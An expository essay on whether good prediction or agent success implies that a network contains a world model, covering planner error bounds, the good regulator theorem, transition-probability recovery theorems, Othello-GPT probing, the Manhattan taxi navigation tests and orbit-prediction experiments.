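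### A failure that begins in training

Bachmann and Nagarajan think the compounding argument misses a deeper problem. It assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well and makes mistakes only when generating text. They found a simple task on which training doesn't teach the model to predict the next token well.

The task is to find a route through a star-shaped network, with several separate paths leading out from the center. The model receives the links in shuffled order, along with the center and the end point of one path, and must list the points on that path, starting from the center. Only the first step is hard, because every later point has just one link leading outward. A solver can avoid that difficulty by working back from the end point.

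During training, a language model predicts each token of an answer from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. In this task, it can therefore predict every point after the first by finding the previous point in the list of links and copying the other end. Once it has learned this shortcut, only the first point can train it to trace the path backward. That provides very little to learn from, because tracing the path takes several steps, and the model's guess stays at chance until it gets all of them right.

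Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and a recurrent network called Mamba on up to 200,000 of these puzzles, until they fit the training answers perfectly. On new puzzles of the same size, the networks did no better than picking a path at random. Given a random first step, nearly all the networks followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. They did much better when they had to list the path in reverse, so they were able to solve the puzzles. Hiding the earlier tokens of the answer during training also worked on some of the easier puzzles, but on most of the others the networks couldn't fit even the training data.

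This failure can add little to the average loss. A model that guesses among five paths has a loss of log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits on the first point and none after it. If each path had 100 points, the average would be 0.023 bits per token, but four out of five answers would be wrong. This is consistent with the theorem about zero excess loss, since the networks never reached zero excess loss on new puzzles. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose a similar problem, because an author may have to plan a later passage before writing an earlier one, but they didn't test this.

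### Why planners go beyond the data

A planner uses a world model to compare actions before taking any. One common kind generates hundreds of action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and carries out all or part of the one predicted to end closest to the goal. Then it plans again.

The training data often come from competent people or programs, so the data contain few foolish actions. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner also considers foolish actions, which lead to states where the model has to extrapolate. Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost makes this worse. If the predicted costs are too low for some of 300 plans and too high for others, the plan with the lowest prediction is likely to be one whose prediction is too low.

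You and colleagues prove a simple limit on the damage. Let g be the largest difference between predicted and true cost among all the plans the planner considers. Then

true cost of the chosen plan − true cost of the best plan ≤ 2g.

The chosen plan's true cost is at most g above its predicted cost. Its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's predicted cost, which is at most g above the best plan's true cost. For example, suppose the best plan would leave a robot 10 cm from its goal, but the model predicts 13 cm. Another plan would leave it 16 cm away, but the model predicts just under 13 cm. The planner picks the second plan, and the robot ends up 6 cm farther from the goal than it would have under the best plan, although neither prediction was off by much more than 3 cm.

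The average error on recorded data can't limit g. A model could be exact in every recorded state and still predict that driving through a wall is the quickest way to the kitchen. But the planner chooses wrongly only if the model underestimates the cost of a bad plan or overestimates the cost of the best one. If the model overestimated every cost by the same amount, g could be large and the planner would still choose correctly.

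### Does better prediction lead to better plans?

You and colleagues also trained models for two simulated tasks, one of which was pushing a block to a target. Three models trained the same way on that task had similar prediction losses (0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103), but their planners succeeded between 78 and 92 percent of the time. Across all the runs, prediction loss had a rank correlation of 0.024 with success, while a score for accuracy on the states the planner could reach had a rank correlation of 0.62. With three runs per condition, these figures are only suggestive. The researchers also claim to prove that the correlation between average error and success must approach zero once plans go outside the training data, but their proof shows only that a low average error can't guarantee good planning. The two could still tend to improve together.

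Cheung and He (2026) tested this more directly in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. They continued training a published JEPA model on the block-pushing task, using three random seeds and saving the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave fifteen checkpoints. To measure prediction error in physical terms, they trained a separate network to convert the model's internal summaries of observations into positions and angles.

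| Passes through the data | One-step error | Planning success | Success where data were sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00334 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.00227 | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 0.00211 | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 0.00207 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 0.00203 | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 0.00201 | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first pass improved both prediction and planning. After that, prediction error kept falling but planning success barely changed, and the correlation between them across the fifteen checkpoints was −0.010. If the original model is included, the correlation becomes −0.88, almost entirely because of the first pass. Success still had room to improve, since it was below 90 percent where the training data were sparse.

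But the correlation of −0.010 is weaker evidence than it looks. If success had kept rising at the same rate per unit of error removed as in the first pass, the later passes would have added only about 1 percentage point. A single test of 50 trajectories can't detect differences below about 4 to 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed that gain. A second task, moving an agent between two rooms, gives better evidence. More training reduced the error by 93 percent, but success changed by −0.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from −4.2 to +3.1. The original model's success rate on this task was between 82 and 88 percent, so it had room to improve.

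An average error can mislead because planning depends on differences between plans. Suppose a driver has to choose the fastest of three routes, and two models predict the travel times in minutes:

| Route | True time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 26 |
| 2 | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 30 |

Model A has a mean squared error of 400, but a driver using it still picks the fastest route, because its error is the same for every route and cancels when the driver compares them. With model B, the driver picks the wrong route even though the mean squared error is only 12.

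In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) split the errors of four kinds of world model into two parts. They restarted a simulator from the same state to try 300 sequences of actions, then separated the error common to all 300 predicted outcomes from the error in how the outcomes differed. The common part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error.

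This doesn't always happen. In a separate experiment with another model, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks. An error in predicted position doesn't always cancel out the way an error in travel time does. If a model predicts that every plan will end 20 cm to the right of where it really ends, the planner will favor plans that end too far to the left.

### Planning perfectly with a false model

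Reinforcement learning is a way of training agents to earn rewards, and its researchers call the total reward that an agent can expect from a state the state's value. Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a model used for planning needs to be right only about rewards and expected values. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of value functions and policies (rules for choosing actions), if planning calculations with them give the same results. For a single action, this means that both predict the same reward and that

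Σ Q(s′) v(s′) = Σ P(s′) v(s′)

for every value function v in the set. The sums run over possible next states s′, with P the true probabilities and Q the model's.

For example, suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and half the time to a state worth 0. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 5, gives the same expected value. Its log loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to both states that occur, but a planner that uses it will value the action correctly. Similarly, a delivery robot's model could be wrong about every picture on the walls and still guide the robot correctly.

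The false model stops working if the goal changes. If the third state becomes worth 100, the planner will choose the action to reach that state, even though the action never leads there. Adding goals to the set excludes more false models. In the extreme case, the set includes a separate goal for each state, worth 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The expected value of that goal is the probability of reaching the state, so a model that gets all these values right must have Q = P. This suggests that an agent's success at enough different goals can reveal a lot about its model.

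### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to infer a model from success is a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, whose title states its conclusion, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator here is something that selects an action based on the state of a system, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator keeps the entropy of the outcome as low as possible, making the outcome as predictable as it can.

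They proved that the simplest such regulator always responds to a given state in the same way. If in one state it sometimes took an action leading to outcome X and sometimes one leading to outcome Y, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two was already more common overall. So all its actions in that state must lead to the same outcome, and it needs only one of them.

The regulator's action is therefore a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model, in a very weak sense of the word. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the function could assign the same action to every state. For example, someone who wants constant light in a room can keep the shutters closed and the lamp on in all weather. This regulates the light perfectly without using any information about the weather.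 In the theorem, the regulator also sees the system's state directly, so it never has to infer or predict anything.

In "Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem" (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth changed the problem so that the regulator needs a real model. His regulator receives only some data about the system and must store a summary of that data before it learns which of many games it will play. If the games are varied enough, the summary must contain a belief state, which is the probability of each possible state of the system given the data.

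A simple version uses bets on whether a hidden switch is on. Each ticket pays $1 if the switch is on, and the player learns the price only after losing access to the data. A ticket is worth buying when the probability that the switch is on exceeds the price. If the price could be anything from $0 to $1, the player has to remember that probability exactly.

Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues proved another version in "A 'Good Regulator Theorem' for Embodied Agents" (2025), showing that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But these beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial, as with the closed shutters.

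### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a theorem about agents that succeed at many goals. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of all these transition probabilities with limited error.

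The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put several of these in order, such as going to the kitchen, then turning on the dishwasher at the next step, then eventually returning to a charger. A goal's depth is the number of simple goals in the sequence, so this example has a depth of three. A goal can also offer alternatives, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them.

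An agent in this framework is a rule that chooses an action from the goal and everything that has happened so far. It has a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less,

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to achieve it at least 72 percent of the time. The definition doesn't require the agent to plan or have consistent beliefs.

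To find P, we can offer the agent a choice between two bets. Both involve returning to s and taking action a there ten times, and counting how often the next state is s′. To bet that this will happen at most k times, the agent must begin by taking action a. To bet that it will happen more than k times, it must begin with a different action, b. There is no time limit, so a good agent can always get back to s, and its chance of winning depends only on P. Its first action then shows which bet it prefers. If P = 0.3, the chances are:

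| k | At most k times | More than k times | Best bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | more than k |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | more than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | more than k |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | at most k |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | at most k |

The best possible agent switches bets at k = 3, so we estimate P as 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.1 must also switch at 3, because the worse bet's chance of winning is always less than 90 percent of the better bet's. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could range from 0.2 to 0.4.

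For N trials, let k* be the value at which the agent switches. It was willing to bet on at most k*, and also on more than k* − 1. Each of those bets must therefore have had a chance of winning of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 47 percent when δ = 0.1. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average, then keeps k* close to the average count, NP. Dividing by N gives an error of at most √(P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))). Since N trials take a goal of depth 2N + 1, the bound in terms of depth is

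error in P ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| Maximum depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.224 | 0.044 |
| 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.0075 | 0.0015 |
| 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.0044 |

Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it does at least a tenth as well as the best possible agent on very long goals. But the bound is weak for rare events. At a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, it allows an error of 0.015 for an event with a probability of 0.01, which is more than the probability itself. Such an event has about a 61 percent chance of never happening in 50 trials, so the best agent always bets on the lower count, and we would estimate the probability as zero. An agent can therefore be very capable, by this definition, even if its model leaves out a one-in-a-hundred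 chance that a certain action leads to disaster.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals all concern the very next state, even perfect success may reveal nothing about how large a given transition probability is. The agent needs to know only which action is more likely to work, so it would make the same choice whether two actions worked 90 and 20 percent of the time or 51 and 50 percent. Longer goals reveal P because they turn it into a count that we can compare with a known number.

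Log loss can test a predictor's probabilities at each step because the predictor outputs them. An agent only makes choices, so we have to infer its probabilities from many of them.

### Testing the theorem's assumptions

The theorem assumes that the agent meets its success rate on every goal, though the proof uses only a small subset of them. Real agents are less consistent. To test whether this matters, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. Yet a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

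Other assumptions are harder to relax. The agent has to be able to return to the same state repeatedly, which excludes actions it can't undo, such as breaking the only copy of something. The probabilities also have to stay the same. In a large environment, an agent may never be in the same state twice.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two other assumptions. Richens and colleagues consider only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. An agent that picked between the two bets by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of winning, whatever P was, so its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes proves that this is the only escape. If δ is below 1/2, the agent has to favor the better bet whenever the chances are far enough apart, and the point where its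 preference changes reveals P. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)].

With 50 trials, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, this comes to 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomize. With δ = 0.4, it rises to 0.18.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. A bet on at most three successes in ten trials combines 176 sequences of results, and the agent wins if any of them occurs. Each of his goals offers only two sequences. In one, the transition to s′ happens r times in a row, and in the other, it fails t times in a row. The best agent compares P^r with (1 − P)^t. If P = 0.3, it prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.30 against 0.24), but prefers three failures in a row to one success (0.34 against 0.30). These two choices show that P is between 0.276 and 0.318.

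As goals of this kind get longer, the possible error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the general bound by Richens and colleagues. But some of these goals are almost impossible to achieve. If P = 0.3, even the best agent will see 50 failures in a row less than once in 50 million attempts, so nobody could check by experiment that another agent does nearly as well as the best one.

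### What an agent must know when it can't see everything

Cifuentes's other extension covers agents that see only partial or unreliable signs of the current state. Surprisingly, success at these goals still requires an agent to know the transition probabilities, even if every state looks the same to it.

This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, and an agent can achieve them without knowing that it has. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach state s and take action a there as many times as the bet requires. It only has to know at the start which bet is more likely to win. Cifuentes notes that this depends on unlimited time, and that the result might not hold if slow success counted for less.

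It would be more natural to state goals in terms of what the agent can observe, but then the theorem no longer holds in general. If every state looks the same, the best way to achieve a goal about observations doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so we can't infer them from the agent's choices. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities we could recover in less extreme cases. By analogy with causal states, we might expect to recover only distinctions that affect what the agent can observe, so we still couldn't tell the machine with six identical coins on its gears from a machine with one.

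### New conditions and causal models

An agent may have to cope with new environments as well as new goals. In "Robust agents learn causal world models" (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

In the example of the lamp and the coin, suppose someone forces the lamp to red and offers a bet on heads that is worth taking only if the probability of heads is above 0.7. The bet is good if the lamp's current drives the magnet, which makes the probability 0.8, but not if a hidden switch controls both, which leaves it at 0.55. An agent that chooses correctly on both kinds of machine must have information about the wiring that it couldn't get just by watching.

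Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new conditions requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose an environment's state consists of two variables, X and Y, that change at the same moment. An agent can pursue any goal perfectly if it knows how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action. It doesn't need to know whether X affects Y or Y affects X, which these probabilities almost never determine. But it would need to know this if someone else took control of X.

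The transition probabilities contain some causal information, because they describe the effects of the agent's own actions. A passive predictor can't always learn these effects, especially if the actions in its training data vary too little. The agent's success therefore shows that it has information about what its actions do, but not necessarily about how the parts of its environment affect one another.

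### Does the agent contain the model that we extract?

Richens and colleagues write that the world model is "encoded in the agent's policy." They prove that the transition probabilities can be inferred from the agent's choices, but they do not claim that the agent uses a model to plan or knows the probabilities in any deeper sense.

Information can be extracted from something that doesn't represent it in a usable form. A complete table of the distances between a country's towns determines a map of them, up to rotation and reflection, but a driver who has only the table still has to calculate the map. Similarly, an agent could have a list of the correct first actions for the bets about P. We could recover P by finding where the actions in the list change, even though no part of the agent computed or stored P as a number.

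A list of answers is plausible only for a small number of goals, though. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are more than 2⁶⁰⁰ goals that offer two sequences of three steps each. No physical system could list an answer for every one, so an agent that succeeded at all of them would need a compact way to work the answers out, such as a table of transition probabilities and a planning procedure. The theorem doesn't show that this is the only way, or that a trained network would use it. No experiment can test an agent on more than a tiny fraction of those goals.

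An agent can also have an accurate model but plan badly. It will then fail at many goals, and we may recover a poor model from its behavior or none at all. Richens and colleagues note that researchers might still find the accurate model by examining the network's internal activity.

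## What tests of trained models have found

An agent's behavior reveals only part of what its network has learned, so researchers also test networks directly. They train a network on data from a world whose rules they fully know, such as a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system. Then they measure its predictions and its knowledge of that world separately, and compare the two. Networks that predict almost perfectly have done very well on some measures of that knowledge and very badly on others.

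### Reading the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board.

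According to the theory of causal states, a perfect predictor of these games must keep track of the board, because current and future legal moves depend on the discs on it and whose turn it is.

In games it had not seen, the move Othello-GPT ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this low error rate. Li and colleagues trained a second network without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

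They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. Nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7 percent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent.

A nonlinear probe can do some of the computation itself, so perhaps the probe rather than the network computed the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this objection and how a change of labels answered it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes work if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that these probes were more than 99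 percent accurate from the end of the fourth layer onward.

The network's task is the same on every turn, so it has little need to represent discs by color. To recover a disc's color, a probe would have to combine two facts: whether the disc belongs to the player about to move, and which color that player is. The disc is black if it belongs to that player and the player is Black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player is White. No weighted sum of the two facts gives the right answer in all four cases. The first linear probes failed because they tested for color instead of ownership, although the network had the information needed to determine the color.

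A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading, because a record of who played where is enough to get many squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore used a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed color. The linear probe classified about 99 percent of squares correctly and closed 92 percent of the gap between this baseline and the best possible score, so the network keeps track of the color changes. The network's predicted moves were legal 99.9 percent of the time overall, but 98.7 percent of the time after a player had to pass. The input doesn't mark passes, so the network has to infer them.

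### Changing the board inside the network

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted an error for each legal move the network missed and each illegal move it included. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

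Low loss does not guarantee the second result, because those boards never occur in the training data. The part of the network that turns a board into legal moves seems to work even for them.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that editing one layer of Othello-GPT has some effect, but editing several has more. It compares the network's internal activity to scratch paper, on which several layers build up the board while others already use it. A weak effect from editing one layer therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't use the board.

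### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board 60 times in sequence, as a person would after each move. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron from earlier work that follows a much narrower rule. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it can be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

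To find out how common such rules are, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron in one of the later layers. Each tree predicts how active its neuron will be from the answers to up to four questions about the board. The trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7).

They also tested whether the rules affect the network's predictions. For each square outside the central 16, they chose two patterns of discs that would each make a move there legal. They then switched off the neurons whose rules matched the first pattern. The probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of positions with the first pattern, compared with 8 percent of positions with the second. So the rules do affect the predictions, but in most positions the network had other ways of finding the move. Singh and colleagues also mention mechanisms that track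 changes of color without using local rules.

Probes and edits test which facts the network represents, while decision trees describe how it computes them. Finding local rules therefore doesn't rule out a world model, though some researchers treat it as evidence against one. A collection of rules that gets 99 percent of squares right is still a representation of the board, though a much longer one than the rulebook. With 64 squares, it makes an average of about 0.6 errors per board. The result also doesn't depend on one small network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and presents its results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board's layout.

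### Do two routes to the same place lead to the same predictions?

Legal predictions alone are weak evidence that a model represents the state of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A move is illegal only if the column is full. A model that always gives every column a probability of one seventh uses no information about the board. But if every combination of column heights is equally common, no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷ = 99.3 percent of positions, and all the model's moves in those positions are legal.

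They also prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next moves in every state, it allows exactly the legal continuations of every length. This guarantee no longer holds when prediction is only nearly perfect, as with the short windows on the even process.

Their own tests use the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. After we merge states that allow the same continuations, any two that remain can be told apart by a continuation that is possible from only one of them. The definition of causal states applies the same principle to how probable each continuation is, not just to whether it is possible.

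The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, so the same continuations must be valid after both. The researchers generate 30 continuations with the model after the first history, and the model fails if it does not allow every one of them after the second. A model "allows" a continuation if it gives each token a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01.

The distinction test compares the possible continuations of histories that lead to two different states. Precision is the share of the differences predicted by the model that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the model predicts.

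### The taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to routes through Manhattan, based on the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Their street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination, and then the direction of each step, such as north or southeast. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

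As navigators, they were impressive. Given new pairs of origin and destination, they produced valid routes 96 to 99 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Linear probes could usually read the current intersection from the networks' activity. The new tests gave very different results:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
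|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the network's routes. Their algorithm started with the real intersections, added real streets wherever a route followed them, and invented a street only when a route made an impossible turn. The map from the random-walk network contained streets that ran in a different direction from their labels and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the network's mistakes.

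The practical test was a detour. At each step, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn, with some probability, by another legal turn picked at random. The table shows how often the networks still completed a valid route:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% per turn | 10% per turn | 50% per turn | 75% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
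| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens. If the test routes were about as long and each turn had a 1 percent chance of a detour, 67 percent of the routes (0.99⁴⁰) would have no detours. The first network completed 69 percent, which suggests that a single detour usually prevented it from completing a route.

### How much of the failure comes from the test?

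The tests compare each network with the street map, which even a perfect predictor of shortest routes wouldn't match. It would assign zero probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would miss many continuations that the map allows. The training data therefore partly explains the low recall of the first two networks. Detours also test these networks on routes that could not appear in their training data, because no shortest route contains a wrong turn. Their failure is a serious weakness in a navigator, but it doesn't show that they predicted their own data badly.

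The random walks were not only more varied than the shortest routes but also more numerous, at 91 million compared with 2.9 million, and the network trained on them was 17 times as large. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on routes with traffic was as large as the random-walk network and had 31 million sequences, yet it did no better on most measures than the one trained on shortest routes.

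For the random-walk network, the main failure was in compression, and that score depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network's map is incoherent at every threshold. The network never gets a perfect score, but at a threshold of 0.0001 it does much better than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests. The test is also strict, because a single mismatch fails it. If 30 continuations have 50 turns each, all 1,500 turns must match. A model with a mismatch on one turn in 2,000 would still fail 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,500 = 53 percent of the time. A low compression score can therefore come from many small errors in probability, just as a small excess loss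 per symbol adds up over a long text.

On Othello, the network trained on random games had nearly perfect scores on the same tests (0.98, 0.99 and 1.00). Li and colleagues had also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, which scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for recall. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of the moves with random legal ones, the random-game network still finished 97 percent of games without an illegal move, while the championship network finished only 5 percent. The championship network had been trained on far less data and was already a worse predictor, since its first choice was illegal in 5.17 percent of positions.

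Vafa and colleagues also gave language models a seating puzzle with three people and three chairs. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues the same way for both sets in only 21 percent of cases. The result shows only that a model can reliably solve puzzles with complete information without reliably tracking partial information.

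### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and this force explained much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

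Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence listed the positions of the planets and their star at intervals of either a week or six months. On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, and it could continue orbits accurately over long periods.

To test what the network had learned, the researchers used a method they call an inductive-bias probe. They trained the network further on a small set of examples whose correct outputs depended only on the state of the world, then looked at how it extrapolated to other inputs. A network that works with the right state should treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state, and usually differently if they don't. The researchers repeated the test with many invented sets of outputs, because any one set could favor the network by chance.

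For the orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses and their positions and velocities relative to the star. The network often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones. Fine-tuned on 1 percent of the forces in our own solar system, it predicted the others badly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Newton's formula is

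F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers gave a model the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

This failure may come partly from what the model was asked to predict. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move by the same factor. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, so the recorded positions contain almost no information about their masses. Even a model that predicted the orbits perfectly couldn't determine the strength of the force on a new planet. But the orbits do show how acceleration changes with distance, and three of the five formulas don't include distance at all. The failure on our own solar system is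 also harder to explain this way, since the example forces there could have revealed each planet's mass.

### When the orbit doesn't determine the law

Some data fit more than one law of motion, so even a perfect fit can't show which law produced them. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) compare gravity with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. If both cause an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1, an object circling at that distance with a speed of 1 follows the same path under either law.

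The two laws predict different motions when the object is released from rest at a distance of 2, because the acceleration is then 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted distances differ by about 0.138. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, each release provides 0.138² / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.95 nats of expected evidence, so four releases provide more than 3 nats in expectation.

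This ambiguity doesn't explain the network's failure in the orbit experiment. Its training data had orbits shaped like those of known planets around other stars, many of them ellipses. A planet on an elliptical orbit moves through a range of distances from its star, and its changes in speed show how the force varies with distance.

### Getting a network to represent force

In a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the original network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the trained network's token embeddings only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. This imprecision makes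 it hard to compute a force that depends on distance.

The bins are also too wide to show the force of gravity clearly in a few positions. Each is 100/7,000 = 0.0143 astronomical units wide, where one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. For a planet at that distance, gravity changes the weekly movement by about 0.0145 units from one week to the next. Measuring that change takes three weekly positions, and it is only about as large as one bin, so a network should predict much better by fitting a curve through many positions.

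Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates instead of bins, and added random noise to the earlier positions during training so that the network learned to recover from its own errors. With these changes, it predicted orbits better than a network using bins. They then varied how many past positions it could see, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the dimensions of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
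|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given two positions as context represented Newton's force almost exactly, while the one given a hundred represented Kepler's ellipse. The network with the longer context also predicted better, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. So in this experiment the better predictor learned the less general description, and the researchers got the more general one only by withholding information that would have improved the network's predictions.

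Liu and colleagues used a simpler setup than the original, with one planet at a time, one time interval and the same strength of gravity in every system. They used a linear probe to show that the force is present in the network, but they didn't repeat the fine-tuning experiment, so we don't know whether their network would have passed it. They speculate that a network with Newton's force should perform better in unfamiliar situations. Vafa and colleagues cite a similar earlier success, in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

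### Weather forecasts as a test on real data

Weather models are a harder case because nobody knows the atmosphere's complete rules or state. In 2023, Rémi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast, a network trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It had lower errors than the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures.

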